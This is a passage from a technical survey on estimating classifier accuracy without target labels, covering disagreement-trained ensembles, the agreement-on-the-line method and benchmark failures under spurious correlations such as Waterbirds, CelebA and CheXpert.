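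Disagreement alone is thus weak evidence that two networks use different features. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) therefore train a network with several output layers, or heads, to give statistically independent answers on unlabelled target data, so that one head's answer gives no information about another's. They tested this method, DivDis, on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matches the bird in every training image. On the worst combination of bird and background, its better head was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% for a plain ensemble and 33.4% for the method of Teney and colleagues.

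Whether full disagreement or independence works better depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied how often the digit matched the photograph in the unlabelled images. D-BAT worked best when the digit never matched, and DivDis when it matched half the time. At other rates, accuracy fell by as much as 30 points. To choose the right method, an operator would have to know how often the simple feature fails, which is close to what an error predictor is supposed to find out. Using more than two networks brought no meaningful improvement. Benoit and colleagues also proved that a large set of networks can all disagree with each other as required even though none of them beats chance.

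### From disagreement to an error estimate

The experiments with these three methods measure the accuracy of the resulting networks, not how well their agreement predicts error. Pagliardini and colleagues come closest to testing this by measuring confidence. They trained ensembles on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Plain ensembles were often more than 90% confident, while D-BAT ensembles were mostly below 70%. This is an improvement, but an error predictor must also assign high confidence to unfamiliar images that the model classifies correctly.

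Suppose one head uses the digit and another the photograph, and the target data has two classes and random digits. The heads agree on every source image and on half of the target images, so a threshold predictor estimates an accuracy of 50% for both. This is correct for the digit head, but the photograph head may be right every time. Their disagreement shows that the correct answer depends on which feature determines the label, but not which feature that is. The estimate could be worse for a D-BAT pair, because D-BAT trains the second network to disagree with the first even where the digit happens to be right.

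Lee and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by requesting labels for the images on which the heads disagree most. On the paired digits, one label was enough to pick the better head. They also suggest inspecting which part of an image each head responds to, which requires someone who knows the task but no target labels.

In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) used ensembles trained to disagree to predict errors. They start with an ordinary ensemble and flag every target input on which its majority vote differs from the deployed model's prediction. They then train a new ensemble on the source data and, with a small weight, on the flagged inputs, using the majority vote as a provisional label. After five rounds, they estimate accuracy as the share of target inputs that are not flagged.

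They tested two versions on 59 pairs of source and target datasets. The first uses networks with different random starting weights, and the second also trains the networks to represent source and target inputs similarly. On wildlife camera photographs, the first version had an estimation error of 0.015, compared with 0.388 for average confidence and 0.177 for the average confidence of an ensemble. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the first version's error was 0.149 and the second's was 0.022.

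Chen and colleagues note that an ensemble that repeats the model's mistakes will overestimate the model's accuracy. Their guarantee requires that, on mistakes not yet flagged, the new networks either are right or disagree with one another. Networks that all follow the digit fail this requirement because they make the same wrong prediction. If the first ensemble agrees with the model everywhere, it flags nothing, and the later rounds have no provisional labels to learn from. None of the 59 pairs contains a planted spurious feature, so the results do not show how well the method would work with one.

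A related approach detects that a model has probably become unreliable without estimating its accuracy. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, train networks to disagree with the model on as many target inputs as possible while keeping their source accuracy. Because such training can produce disagreement on any inputs, they repeat it with unseen source inputs and compare the two disagreement rates. With ten tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital, the test detected the shift 97% of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Disagreement within a plain ensemble detected it 10% of the time. The test assumes that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed.

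Recent work continues to use varied ensembles mainly for other purposes. *ST-LoRA* (2026) trains each ensemble member on differently altered images, and reports better-calibrated uncertainty when crop images are corrupted. Others train a single critic to disagree and use the result to bound the error. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) finds that minimising the losses used for both these critics and D-BAT is not guaranteed to maximise disagreement, even with unlimited data. Two networks may therefore agree on the target because training failed to find a disagreement that exists.

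## Agreement between models when they share a spurious feature

Agreement between models predicted accuracy well on new photographs, but its prediction was 85 points off on randomised digits, where the networks made the same mistakes. The theorem that disagreement equals error for collectively calibrated networks helps explain the difference.

### When disagreement equals error

To prove the theorem, Jiang and colleagues treat the networks from repeated training runs as an ensemble. The ensemble's probability for a class is the share of networks that predict that class.

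Take the inputs for which 70% of the networks answer A and 30% answer B, the only other class. Two networks picked at random disagree if the first answers A and the second B, or the other way round:

$$0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$$

If the ensemble is calibrated, A is correct for 70% of these inputs, and the 30% of networks that answer B are wrong on them. B is correct for the other 30%, and the 70% of networks that answer A are wrong on those. The average error is therefore also $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$.

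If a share $q$ of the networks answer A, disagreement and error both equal $2q(1-q)$, so they are also equal over the whole dataset. The correct labels occur in the same proportions as the networks' answers. Comparing a network with another network therefore gives the same result as comparing it with the labels.

Disagreement equals error only on average over inputs. When 70% of the networks answer A and the rest answer B, disagreement on that input is 42%, while the error is 30% if A is correct and 70% if B is. Calibration means that A is correct on 70% of such inputs, so their average error is also 42%.

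The disagreement rate between real networks can be close to their test error. Jiang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying only the starting weights. The networks were wrong on 33.7% of the test images on average, and pairs of them disagreed on 30.7%. The disagreement rate of a single pair was usually close to the average, which the theorem does not explain.

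If every network follows one feature that matches the label half the time, all the networks give the same answer to every input, so disagreement is 0 but the error is 0.5. The ensemble gives its answer a probability of 100% and is right 50% of the time, so the theorem's condition fails. Jiang and colleagues also prove that the gap between disagreement and error is never larger than the ensemble's calibration error, the sum of the mismatches at all probabilities. Here the calibration error is 1, because the class that every network chooses and the class that none chooses each contribute a mismatch of 0.5. The gap can never exceed 1, so the bound does not restrict it.

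Labelled source data might expose the problem. If the feature matches the label in 90% of source inputs, networks that rely only on it never disagree on the source data but are wrong 10% of the time. If the feature always matches the label there, disagreement and error are both zero, so the source labels don't reveal the problem.

Partial reliance on the spurious feature is harder to notice. The expression $2q(1-q)$ has the same value for $q$ and $1-q$, so the networks disagree as much on an input that 80% of them get wrong as on one that 80% get right. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are two classes, that each network has a 95% chance of being right on an ordinary example and a 20% chance on a conflicting one, and that the networks are otherwise independent.

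| Data | Share of conflicting examples | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 10% | 87.5% | 88.3% |
| Target | 50% | 57.5% | 79.3% |

Agreement differs from accuracy by less than one percentage point on the source data, so an operator would have good reason to trust it, but it overestimates accuracy by 22 points on the target data.

### Calibration on the new data

Checking whether an ensemble is calibrated on the target data requires target labels. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular because anyone with enough labels to measure calibration could use them to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their final version after reading a draft of the criticism.

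Kirsch and Gal also simplify the theorem. If $p_k(x)$ is the ensemble's probability for class $k$, the expected disagreement is

$$1 - \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_k p_k(x)^2\Big]$$

This is the error rate the ensemble would have if its probabilities were correct. The expression does not depend on the labels, so it can match the true error only if the probabilities are right on average.

Kirsch and Gal tested whether ensembles are calibrated by training 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluating them on new CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which adds downscaled ImageNet photographs of the same classes. They started with the images on which the networks agreed most and gradually added images on which they disagreed more. Calibration worsened as disagreement grew, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. An ensemble is therefore least calibrated in the cases where an operator has the greatest need for the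 estimate.

However, the gap between disagreement and error levelled off, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. Agreement therefore predicted error better than the calibration bound suggests. Jiang and colleagues had seen something similar on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. When they fine-tuned pretrained networks on one style and tested them on another, disagreement roughly equalled error for all but three combinations (photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs).

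Yu and colleagues provide further evidence that agreement can be useful without calibration. Agreement ranked models almost perfectly on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells, with a rank correlation of 0.979. The correlation was lower, at 0.926, on ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects in forms such as drawings and sculptures, even though the calibration error was much smaller there. But agreement can rank models well and still estimate their accuracy poorly. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that plain agreement missed the true accuracy on RxRx1 by 8.7 points on average, which their own method reduced to 0.3 points.

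### Agreement on a line

The method starts from an observation by Miller and colleagues. When a large collection of models is plotted on a graph of target accuracy against source accuracy, the points often fall close to a straight line. Both axes use the probit scale, written $\Phi^{-1}$, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. It converts 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 98% to about 2.

Drawing this line takes target labels. Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of networks, which takes none, often follows the same line:

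$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{target}}(h)) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{source}}(h)) + b$$

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{target}}(h,h')) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{source}}(h,h')) + b$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are two networks, Acc is accuracy and Agr is the share of inputs on which the two agree. An operator can fit $a$ and $b$ to the agreement of many pairs of networks, then use them to estimate a network's target accuracy from its source accuracy.

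On CIFAR-10.1, for example, the agreement line has $a = 0.857$ and $b = -0.205$. A network with 95% source accuracy has a probit value of 1.645, which the line converts to 1.205, a predicted accuracy of 88.6%. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

A refined version also uses the target agreement of the network in question. For each pair, it estimates the average probit accuracy on the target as

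$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{target}}) + a\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{source}}(h)) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{source}}(h'))}{2} - \Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{source}})\right)$$

and then solves for the individual networks, which requires at least three of them. The table compares this version with two simpler predictors. Estimation errors are in percentage points, and $R^2$ measures how well a straight line fits the agreement data, with 1 for a perfect fit.

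| Target | $R^2$ of agreement | Line method | Confidence with a cut-off | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| Tissue images (Camelyon17) | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

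The line method does not assume that models are calibrated. It works for pairs of networks with different architectures and for snapshots of a single network at different points in training. For other kinds of model, such as random forests, agreement and accuracy do not follow the same line, and Baek and colleagues do not explain why neural networks differ. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) applies the method to fine-tuned foundation models.

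The line method depends on how agreement changes between source and target. If networks share mistakes to the same extent on both, the effect of those shared mistakes largely cancels. A spurious feature disrupts this cancellation, because the networks share few mistakes where the feature works and many where it fails. For the invented networks with 88.3% agreement on the source and 79.3% on the target, the refined formula gives an accuracy of 78–79% for any slope between 0.5 and 1, while their true accuracy is 57.5%. The formula corrects the estimate by the difference between agreement and accuracy on the source, where the two are almost equal.

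### Five hundred models on six datasets

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, tested whether the straight line survives when the mixture of groups in the data changes. In their basic design, 90% of the training images come from a majority group and 10% from a minority group, and the target contains equal numbers of both. If $M$ and $m$ are a model's accuracies on the two groups,

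$$\text{source accuracy} = 0.9M + 0.1m, \qquad \text{target accuracy} = 0.5M + 0.5m$$

Three of their datasets have a spurious correlation:

- cats and dogs, with 88% of the cats indoors and 88% of the dogs outdoors;
- waterbirds and landbirds, with 80% of each against the matching background;
- things that move by air or by land, with aeroplanes making up 90% of the first class and horses 90% of the second. The rest are birds and cars.

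The other three have a rare group but no link between group and label. In one, for example, 67% of the training images in each class are photographs and 33% are cartoons.

For each dataset, Liang and colleagues trained 500 models, one for every combination of five architectures, five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training lengths. When they plotted minority-group accuracy against majority-group accuracy, the models lay along a curve. The curve was much more pronounced on the datasets with a spurious correlation, and along part of it, models that did better on the majority group did worse on the minority group. The curve also appeared with networks trained from scratch and with three training methods designed to withstand distribution shifts.

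The probit scale straightened the curve on the three datasets without a spurious correlation. On the three datasets with one, the curve remained.

Liang and colleagues then added the agreement between 500 random pairs of models to the plots. Without a spurious correlation, agreement and accuracy lined up almost perfectly, as Baek and colleagues had found. When there was a spurious correlation, agreement formed a separate curve above the accuracy curve, so using agreement to estimate accuracy would give too high a figure. Liang and colleagues suggest that this happens because all the models pick up the same spurious feature to some degree.

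The direction of the error is clear, but its size is not, because the comparison uses smoothed curves rather than estimates for individual models. It is also uncertain how strongly the target breaks the correlation. Liang and colleagues define the groups by context, such as indoors and outdoors, but if 88% of cats are indoors and 88% of dogs are outdoors, neither context has to be the majority. A split of about 90 to 10 fits better if the majority are images that match the correlation and the minority are images that conflict with it.

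Liang and colleagues ran a controlled experiment that rules out some other explanations for the curve. They used the aeroplanes, birds, cars and horses to make four training sets that differed in the strength of the correlation, and used the same test images for all four. Every training set had 10,000 images, with 5,000 in each class, and contained 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals. Strengthening the correlation therefore meant replacing birds with aeroplanes and the same number of cars with horses. The stronger the correlation, the more the accuracy curve bent.

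The amount of data and the balance of classes and groups did not change, so they cannot explain the result. This is good evidence that spurious correlations cause the curve. However, the experiment did not measure agreement, so it does not show that the overestimate grows with the curve. A theorem in the same paper relates the accuracy gap between groups to the strength of the correlation. It does not help here either, because it assumes that images of a given class look the same in both groups, which excludes a visible feature such as the background.

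### Checking for a straight line

Baek and colleagues, who never claimed that the line is universal, argue that an operator can plot the agreement data without labels and distrust the estimate if the points do not fall on a line. Other predictors offer no such check. This check would have worked on the tissue images and wildlife photographs in the table, where $R^2$ was below 0.5 and the line method was off by about 5 points.

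The check is less dependable under a spurious correlation because a straight line can fit a curve well. If points lie evenly along the parabola $y = x^2$ between 0 and 1, a straight line has an $R^2$ of 0.94. On the upper half of the parabola, from 0.5 to 1, it is 0.99. Baek and colleagues call a fit strong at 0.95 or above and weak at 0.75 or below, but they chose these limits only to sort their eight datasets. An operator whose models are all fairly good would see only a short stretch of the curve. The curve is also harder to see when the groups are mixed, and an operator who does not know about the groups cannot separate them. Liang and colleagues do not report how well a straight line fits their agreement data, so we cannot tell from their experiments whether the warning would have appeared.

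Agreement and accuracy can also follow different straight lines. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement data fit a line with an $R^2$ of 0.996, but that line is steeper than the accuracy line by more than chance would explain. For a network with 95% source accuracy, the agreement line gives 87.6% and the accuracy line 83.5%, a gap of about 4 points that can't be seen from the agreement plot alone.

The agreement plot looks most reassuring when networks rely completely on a spurious feature. Suppose that several networks look only at the digit in the paired images and differ only in how well they read it. Randomising the pairs does not alter the digits, so each pair of networks agrees as often on the target as on the source. All the points therefore lie on a line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, and the method predicts that every network will keep its source accuracy, although with ten classes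 their actual target accuracy would be about 10%.

The check would succeed if some of the networks used the photograph instead. A network that uses the digit and one that uses the photograph would agree on nearly all source images but on only about a tenth of the randomised ones, which would put the pair far below the line. The check therefore depends on having networks that use different features. Varying the architecture and the learning rate may not produce such networks, since Liang and colleagues varied both and still found too much agreement.

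### Lines that reverse

In some cases, models with higher source accuracy have lower target accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this reversal in *Accuracy on the wrong line* by adding wrong labels to data with a spurious correlation. In one experiment, small networks classified coloured handwritten digits as below 5 or not, with colour as the spurious feature. The networks trained until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. Source and target accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but with more wrong labels, target accuracy fell as source accuracy rose.

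The other experiment used satellite images in which the region of the world was correlated with the type of object. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks under three conditions:

| Training labels | Networks fit all training labels | Relation between source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | Yes | Positive |
| Label noise at a rate of 0.5 | Yes | Negative |
| Label noise at a rate of 0.5 | No | Positive, but weaker |

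A spurious correlation was therefore not enough to reverse the line, and neither was noise that the networks had not memorised. Sanyal and colleagues also report evidence that noise alone was not enough on these datasets. A noise rate of 0.5 is far higher than one would expect in carefully labelled data, so the reversal may be rarer in practice than the curve that Liang and colleagues found.

To fit a wrong label, a model needs features that have nothing to do with the task, because the relevant ones point to the right label. Such features do little harm on the source, but a shift can move them. Sanyal and colleagues prove a bound for linear classifiers. Suppose that a shift changes only irrelevant features and tends to push against the classifier's weights on them. An input that the classifier assigned to the positive class then moves to the negative class with probability at least $1 -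 e^{-\Gamma}$, where

$$\Gamma = \frac{n\left(\tau\gamma - C/n\right)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of irrelevant features that the classifier uses, $\tau$ and $M$ are the smallest and largest sizes of its weights on them, $\gamma$ is the average strength of the push, $\sigma$ is the spread of the shift, and $C$ is the classifier's largest positive output. The bound applies if $C \le n\tau\gamma$. For large $n$, $\Gamma$ grows in proportion to $n$, so a classifier that uses many irrelevant features is almost certain to fail. A simple feature can have the same effect, since a network that relies on it treats the complex features as irrelevant.

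In the simulations, source accuracy rose with the size of the training set, while target accuracy fell. At a fixed noise rate, a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise.

These experiments measured accuracy but not agreement. The line method could still work if the accuracy line sloped downward, because it needs the accuracy and agreement lines to coincide, whichever way they slope. But if agreement kept rising while accuracy fell, the method would give its highest estimates to the worst models.

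### Lines that hide a reversal

The straight line may be common on benchmarks because of how researchers built them. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) argues that many popular target datasets do not contain the shifts in spurious correlations that would harm a model. If so, agreement's good record on these benchmarks is weak evidence that it will predict accuracy on a target where such a correlation breaks.

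Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, find that the harmful cases are sometimes present but averaging hides them. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which target images each model classified correctly. They then used an algorithm to search for a subset of these images, of a given size, on which target accuracy had the most negative correlation with source accuracy. They ran the search with some of the models and tested the result on others.

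The clearest case is chest X-rays, which the models classified as with or without a medical finding. The models learned from four source collections and were tested on a fifth, the target. Over all 71,433 target images, source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.86, but on a subset of 55,000 images, more than three quarters of the total, the correlation was −0.60. Other datasets had smaller subsets with a negative correlation, from about half of a collection of online comments to 6% of the sketches in PACS.

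Several checks suggest that the reversal did not arise by chance from searching so many subsets. It held for models not used in the search, including models from different architecture families, although it was weaker for those. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets. It was close to zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the selected images are not simply the hardest ones.

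The evidence that spurious features cause the reversal is less direct. The category "Pleural Other" was more common in the X-ray subset than in the full target (68% against 61%), and the mix of patients by sex and race also differed. However, Salaudeen and colleagues did not identify a spurious feature that the models used.

Their main experiments also measured only accuracy. A line fitted to the whole target could give the right average for it and still be wrong for most of its images. The danger is greatest for a hospital whose patients resemble the selected ones. If its staff relied on the overall line and chose the model with the highest source accuracy, they would tend to get one of the worse models for their patients.

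## Ten predictors on datasets with known spurious correlations

A hospital choosing among X-ray models without labels needs a score that ranks them correctly. In ODP-Bench, Yu and colleagues tested how well ten error predictors do this, using 29 target datasets and 1,444 trained models. Most of the predictors ranked the models well when the target was a corrupted version of the source images. The predictors did worst on the three targets that isolate a known spurious correlation, where some ranked the best models last.

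For each target, Yu and colleagues compared the models' order by score with their order by true accuracy, using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Yu and colleagues call a predictor effective on a target if its correlation is above 0.7.

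A predictor can rank models almost perfectly and still misjudge their accuracy, as agreement did on the cell images of RxRx1. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) treats ranking several models on one dataset and estimating one model's accuracy on several datasets as separate tasks. ODP-Bench's main results concern ranking, so they can't show whether predictors ever overestimate accuracy as much on ordinary photographs as on the randomised digits.

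### What the predictors measure

Three of the ten are familiar: Average Thresholded Confidence, augmentation consistency and the line method based on agreement. A fourth, the difference of confidences, is based on the method of Guillory and colleagues. Yu and colleagues describe the score in their version as the change in average confidence, without the source accuracy. It can therefore rank a poor model whose confidence hardly changes above a good one whose confidence falls. This may be why it ranked models backwards on RxRx1 (−0.738), where Average Thresholded Confidence was almost perfect (0.983).

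Most of the others summarise the prediction matrix, which has a row for each image, a column for each class, and the model's probabilities as entries:

- The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values. It is high when the model is confident and also uses all the classes about equally often.
- MaNo, short for matrix norm, rescales the raw outputs and averages their fourth powers, which gives a high value when each row is concentrated on one class.
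- Confidence Optimal Transport (COT) finds the smallest average change that would turn the model's probabilities into definite labels in the same proportions as the source labels. It takes this average as the predicted error.
- COTT, a variant of COT, counts the images that need a change larger than a cut-off.

The dispersion score instead uses the network's internal features. It groups the images by predicted class and measures how far each group's centre lies from the centre of all the images.

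The tenth predictor is Meta-Distribution Energy, which Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation*. An image's energy is

$$Z(x) = -T\log\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the raw output for class $j$ and $T$ is a constant. The energy is low when the model has a large output for at least one class. The predictor combines the energies of $N$ images:

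$$\text{MDE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{Z(x_i)}}{\sum_{m} e^{Z(x_m)}}$$

Adding the same amount to every image's energy leaves this value unchanged, so it reflects how unevenly energy is distributed among the images, not the average energy. Peng and colleagues link a higher value to a higher loss, so the score should fall as accuracy rises.

Yu and colleagues kept this reversed sign when they averaged the ten predictors, so the energy score lowers the average wherever it predicts well. On CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted photographs, its correlation was −0.832, which is a good result. Reversing the sign would raise that dataset's average from 0.746 to 0.912.

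### Birds, blond men and chest X-rays

In each of the three hardest targets, the images come from a single group on which earlier work had found that models do badly.

Waterbirds is a half-synthetic set of photographs that models classify as waterbirds or landbirds. The spurious feature is the background, which is water or land, and the target is 642 waterbirds on land. CelebA contains photographs of faces, which models classify as blond or not blond. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that the dataset has very few blond men, so models typically learn to use a person's sex to predict hair colour. The target is 180 blond men. CheXpert contains chest X-rays, which models classify by whether the patient is ill. The spurious features are race and sex, and the target is 661 X-rays of ill women.

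| Predictor | CIFAR-10-C | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Thresholded Confidence | 0.951 | 0.219 | 0.392 | 0.052 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.884 | 0.825 | 0.369 | −0.752 |
| Augmentation consistency | 0.818 | −0.194 | 0.027 | −0.786 |
| Agreement (line method) | 0.991 | 0.473 | 0.162 | −0.530 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.934 | 0.449 | 0.498 | 0.327 |
| MaNo | 0.836 | 0.149 | 0.463 | −0.472 |
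| Dispersion | 0.903 | 0.475 | 0.602 | 0.782 |
| Energy (sign reversed) | −0.832 | 0.037 | −0.350 | 0.535 |
| COT | 0.980 | −0.960 | −0.922 | −0.786 |
| COTT | 0.990 | −0.883 | −0.825 | −0.853 |
| Average | 0.746 | 0.059 | 0.042 | −0.248 |

These are the three lowest averages in the benchmark. The energy score's sign does not explain them, because correcting it changes the averages only to 0.052, 0.112 and −0.355.

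A change of background alone does not make accuracy hard to predict. The ten predictors averaged 0.705 on NICO++, which contains photographs of the same classes in settings such as grass, rock and water, and nine of them were effective. Yu and colleagues cite earlier findings that the relation between images and labels changes relatively little in NICO++. They attribute the failures on the three hardest targets to overconfidence. For example, a model that has learned to associate blond hair with women will confidently classify blond men as not blond.

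The difference of confidences was effective on Waterbirds, with a correlation of 0.825, but it was weak on CelebA and ranked models backwards on CheXpert. An operator could hardly have known beforehand which result to expect. Dispersion was more consistent, with positive correlations on all three targets and the only effective result on CheXpert. It might benefit from using internal features, which can retain information that has little influence on a network's answers. But it did very badly, with a correlation of −0.850, on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that models classify as toxic or not.

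On that same collection, Average Thresholded Confidence reached 0.806 and agreement 0.818. CivilComments also has spurious correlations with demographic attributes, but its target is the whole test set of 133,782 comments rather than the worst group. So a predictor can rank models well over a mixture of groups, even though Salaudeen and colleagues found that models with higher source accuracy tended to do worse on about half of these comments.

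The moderate correlations in the table are uncertain, partly because the 30 models for each of the three datasets come from only six combinations of architecture and pretraining, with five random seeds each. The correlations therefore depend heavily on how a predictor orders those six combinations. The true accuracies are also measured imprecisely. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 3.7 points with 180 images and about 2 points with 642 or 661, compared with 0.2 points for the 50,000 images of each corruption in CIFAR-10-C. Models that differ only in their seed could easily swap ranks as a result. But such noise would normally move a correlation towards zero, so it does not explain values like −0.960.

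### Targets with only one correct answer

Those extreme values may have a simpler cause. Every image in the Waterbirds target shows a waterbird, so a perfect model would predict "waterbird" every time. COT compares a model's predictions with the label proportions in the source, where most birds are landbirds, so it would estimate a high error for this perfect model.

Suppose that a quarter of the source images show waterbirds and the models are fully confident in every answer. If a model labels a share $a$ of the target birds as waterbirds, COT's predicted error is $|a - 0.25|$. The nuclear norm, scaled so that its maximum is 1, is $(\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{1-a})/\sqrt{2}$.

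| True accuracy | Accuracy predicted by COT | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 0.89 |
| 25% | 100% | 0.97 |
| 50% | 75% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.97 |
| 100% | 25% | 0.71 |

Above 25%, each further point of accuracy lowers COT's estimate by a point, which would reverse the ranking completely. A network that ignored the background would get the lowest estimate. Real models are probably above 25%, since Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports a worst-group accuracy of 57.3% on Waterbirds for a network with ordinary training. This explanation does not involve simplicity bias. It is an inference from COT's definition, but it fits the strongly negative results for both transport methods on all three targets.

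The assumption of unchanged label proportions also caused errors in tests by Lu and colleagues, who devised COT. COTT overestimated the error on CivilComments, where the proportions differ. Its estimates were off by 4.7 points, compared with 2.3 for Average Thresholded Confidence. Yu and colleagues also suggest that this assumption may explain the failures and concede that the comparison might be unfair to the two methods.

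If we leave out both transport methods and correct the sign of the energy score, the other eight predictors average 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.36 on CelebA and −0.24 on CheXpert, compared with 0.89 on CIFAR-10-C. The single label therefore accounts for part of the gap, but a large part remains.

Confidence, augmentation consistency and agreement do not use the source's label proportions, but they can still be misleading when there are only two classes and every target image belongs to the same one. None of these scores depends on which class a model predicts, so a model that correctly classifies 10% of the waterbirds on land may score the same as one that correctly classifies 90%. The first predicts "landbird" as often as the second predicts "waterbird", and their predictions may be equally confident, equally stable when the image is altered, and equally likely to match those of similar models.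 The scores will tend to be lowest for models that are right about half the time.

Such scores would rank models correctly if every model got most of the target right, and in reverse order if every model got most of it wrong. If some models were above 50% accuracy and others below, the correlation could be close to zero. This would explain the weak results on Waterbirds, and also the reversed ones on CheXpert if most models missed the illness in most of the women. Confirming it would require the models' accuracies. This explanation is compatible with Yu and colleagues' explanation, because a strong spurious correlation could make a model consistently and confidently wrong about a whole group.

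### A check on single categories

Yu and colleagues tested whether the failure comes from the spurious correlation or from having a single group as the target. They returned to PACS and ranked models on each category separately. Each category again has only one correct label, but no strong spurious correlation. They used the five predictors that do not need a variety of labels: Average Thresholded Confidence, the difference of confidences, augmentation consistency, MaNo and agreement.

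| Target | Average of the same five predictors |
|---|---|
| PACS, all categories together | 0.72 |
| PACS, one category at a time | 0.64 to 0.79 |
| Waterbirds | 0.29 |
| CelebA | 0.28 |
| CheXpert | −0.50 |

Restricting the target to one category made almost no difference. Neither the lack of variety among the models nor the small size of the targets is enough to cause the failure, because this check had both. The PACS models come from the same six combinations of architecture and pretraining, and a PACS category has only about 360 images per style on average.

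The check does not cover COT or COTT, and it does not control for how accurate the models are on the target. PACS has seven classes, and Yu and colleagues did not pick its categories for being difficult, so the models probably recognised most of the images in each. The five predictors may work on a single-label target as long as the models are mostly right. A closer control would rank the Waterbirds models on waterbirds over water, which would keep the same two classes and single label but match the background to the bird.

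If overconfidence is the cause, models that are less overconfident should be easier to rank. On PACS, three of the four best predictors did better with models whose pretraining did not rely directly on class labels, and Yu and colleagues suggest that such models are better calibrated. The fourth, Agreement, did best with ordinary supervised pretraining. Four training methods designed to withstand distribution shifts raised the average over all ten predictors from 0.553 to between 0.569 and 0.620. These gains are small, and we can't infer from PACS how large they would be on a dataset with a strong spurious correlation.

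### Whether these features are simple

Yu and colleagues did not measure how simple any of the features are, and spurious features need not be simple. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists textures, backgrounds, infrequent words, clinical heuristics, sex and race among the features that models exploit.

The background in Waterbirds is the most plausibly simple of the spurious features. Water and land differ in colour and texture over much of the image, while a bird's species depends on smaller details. Kumar provides some further evidence by training a network on this dataset to convergence, applying a fixed perturbation to the training images and recording which predictions changed. Predictions changed far more often for conflicting examples than for the others. Kumar concludes that the network classifies most images by one shared rule and fits the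 conflicting ones individually, much as the networks in the slab experiments memorised the examples that their simple feature could not explain.

This fragility is useful during training. Kumar used it to find conflicting examples without group labels and rebalance the data, which raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when rebalancing used the true group labels. The fragility is less likely to help an error predictor, because the network has not memorised the waterbirds in the target and may apply the shared rule to them, giving a stable wrong answer. Augmentation consistency, which also measures how easily answers change, had a correlation of −0.194 on Waterbirds.

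It is less clear whether CelebA is an example of simplicity bias. The intended feature, blond hair, is a patch of pale pixels, which seems simpler than the spurious feature, a person's sex. Yet Nam and colleagues found that a spurious correlation does harm only when its feature is easier to learn than the intended one. Perhaps the networks use something that often accompanies sex, such as hair length. For CheXpert, it is unclear which visible features the models use, or how complex those features are. The results on these two datasets are therefore evidence about spurious correlations in general, but only weak evidence about simplicity bias.

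### Rare classes without a spurious feature

The worst groups in Waterbirds and CelebA also belong to the rarer class in their datasets. Two studies from 2026 suggest that rarity alone can make a model's confidence misleading.

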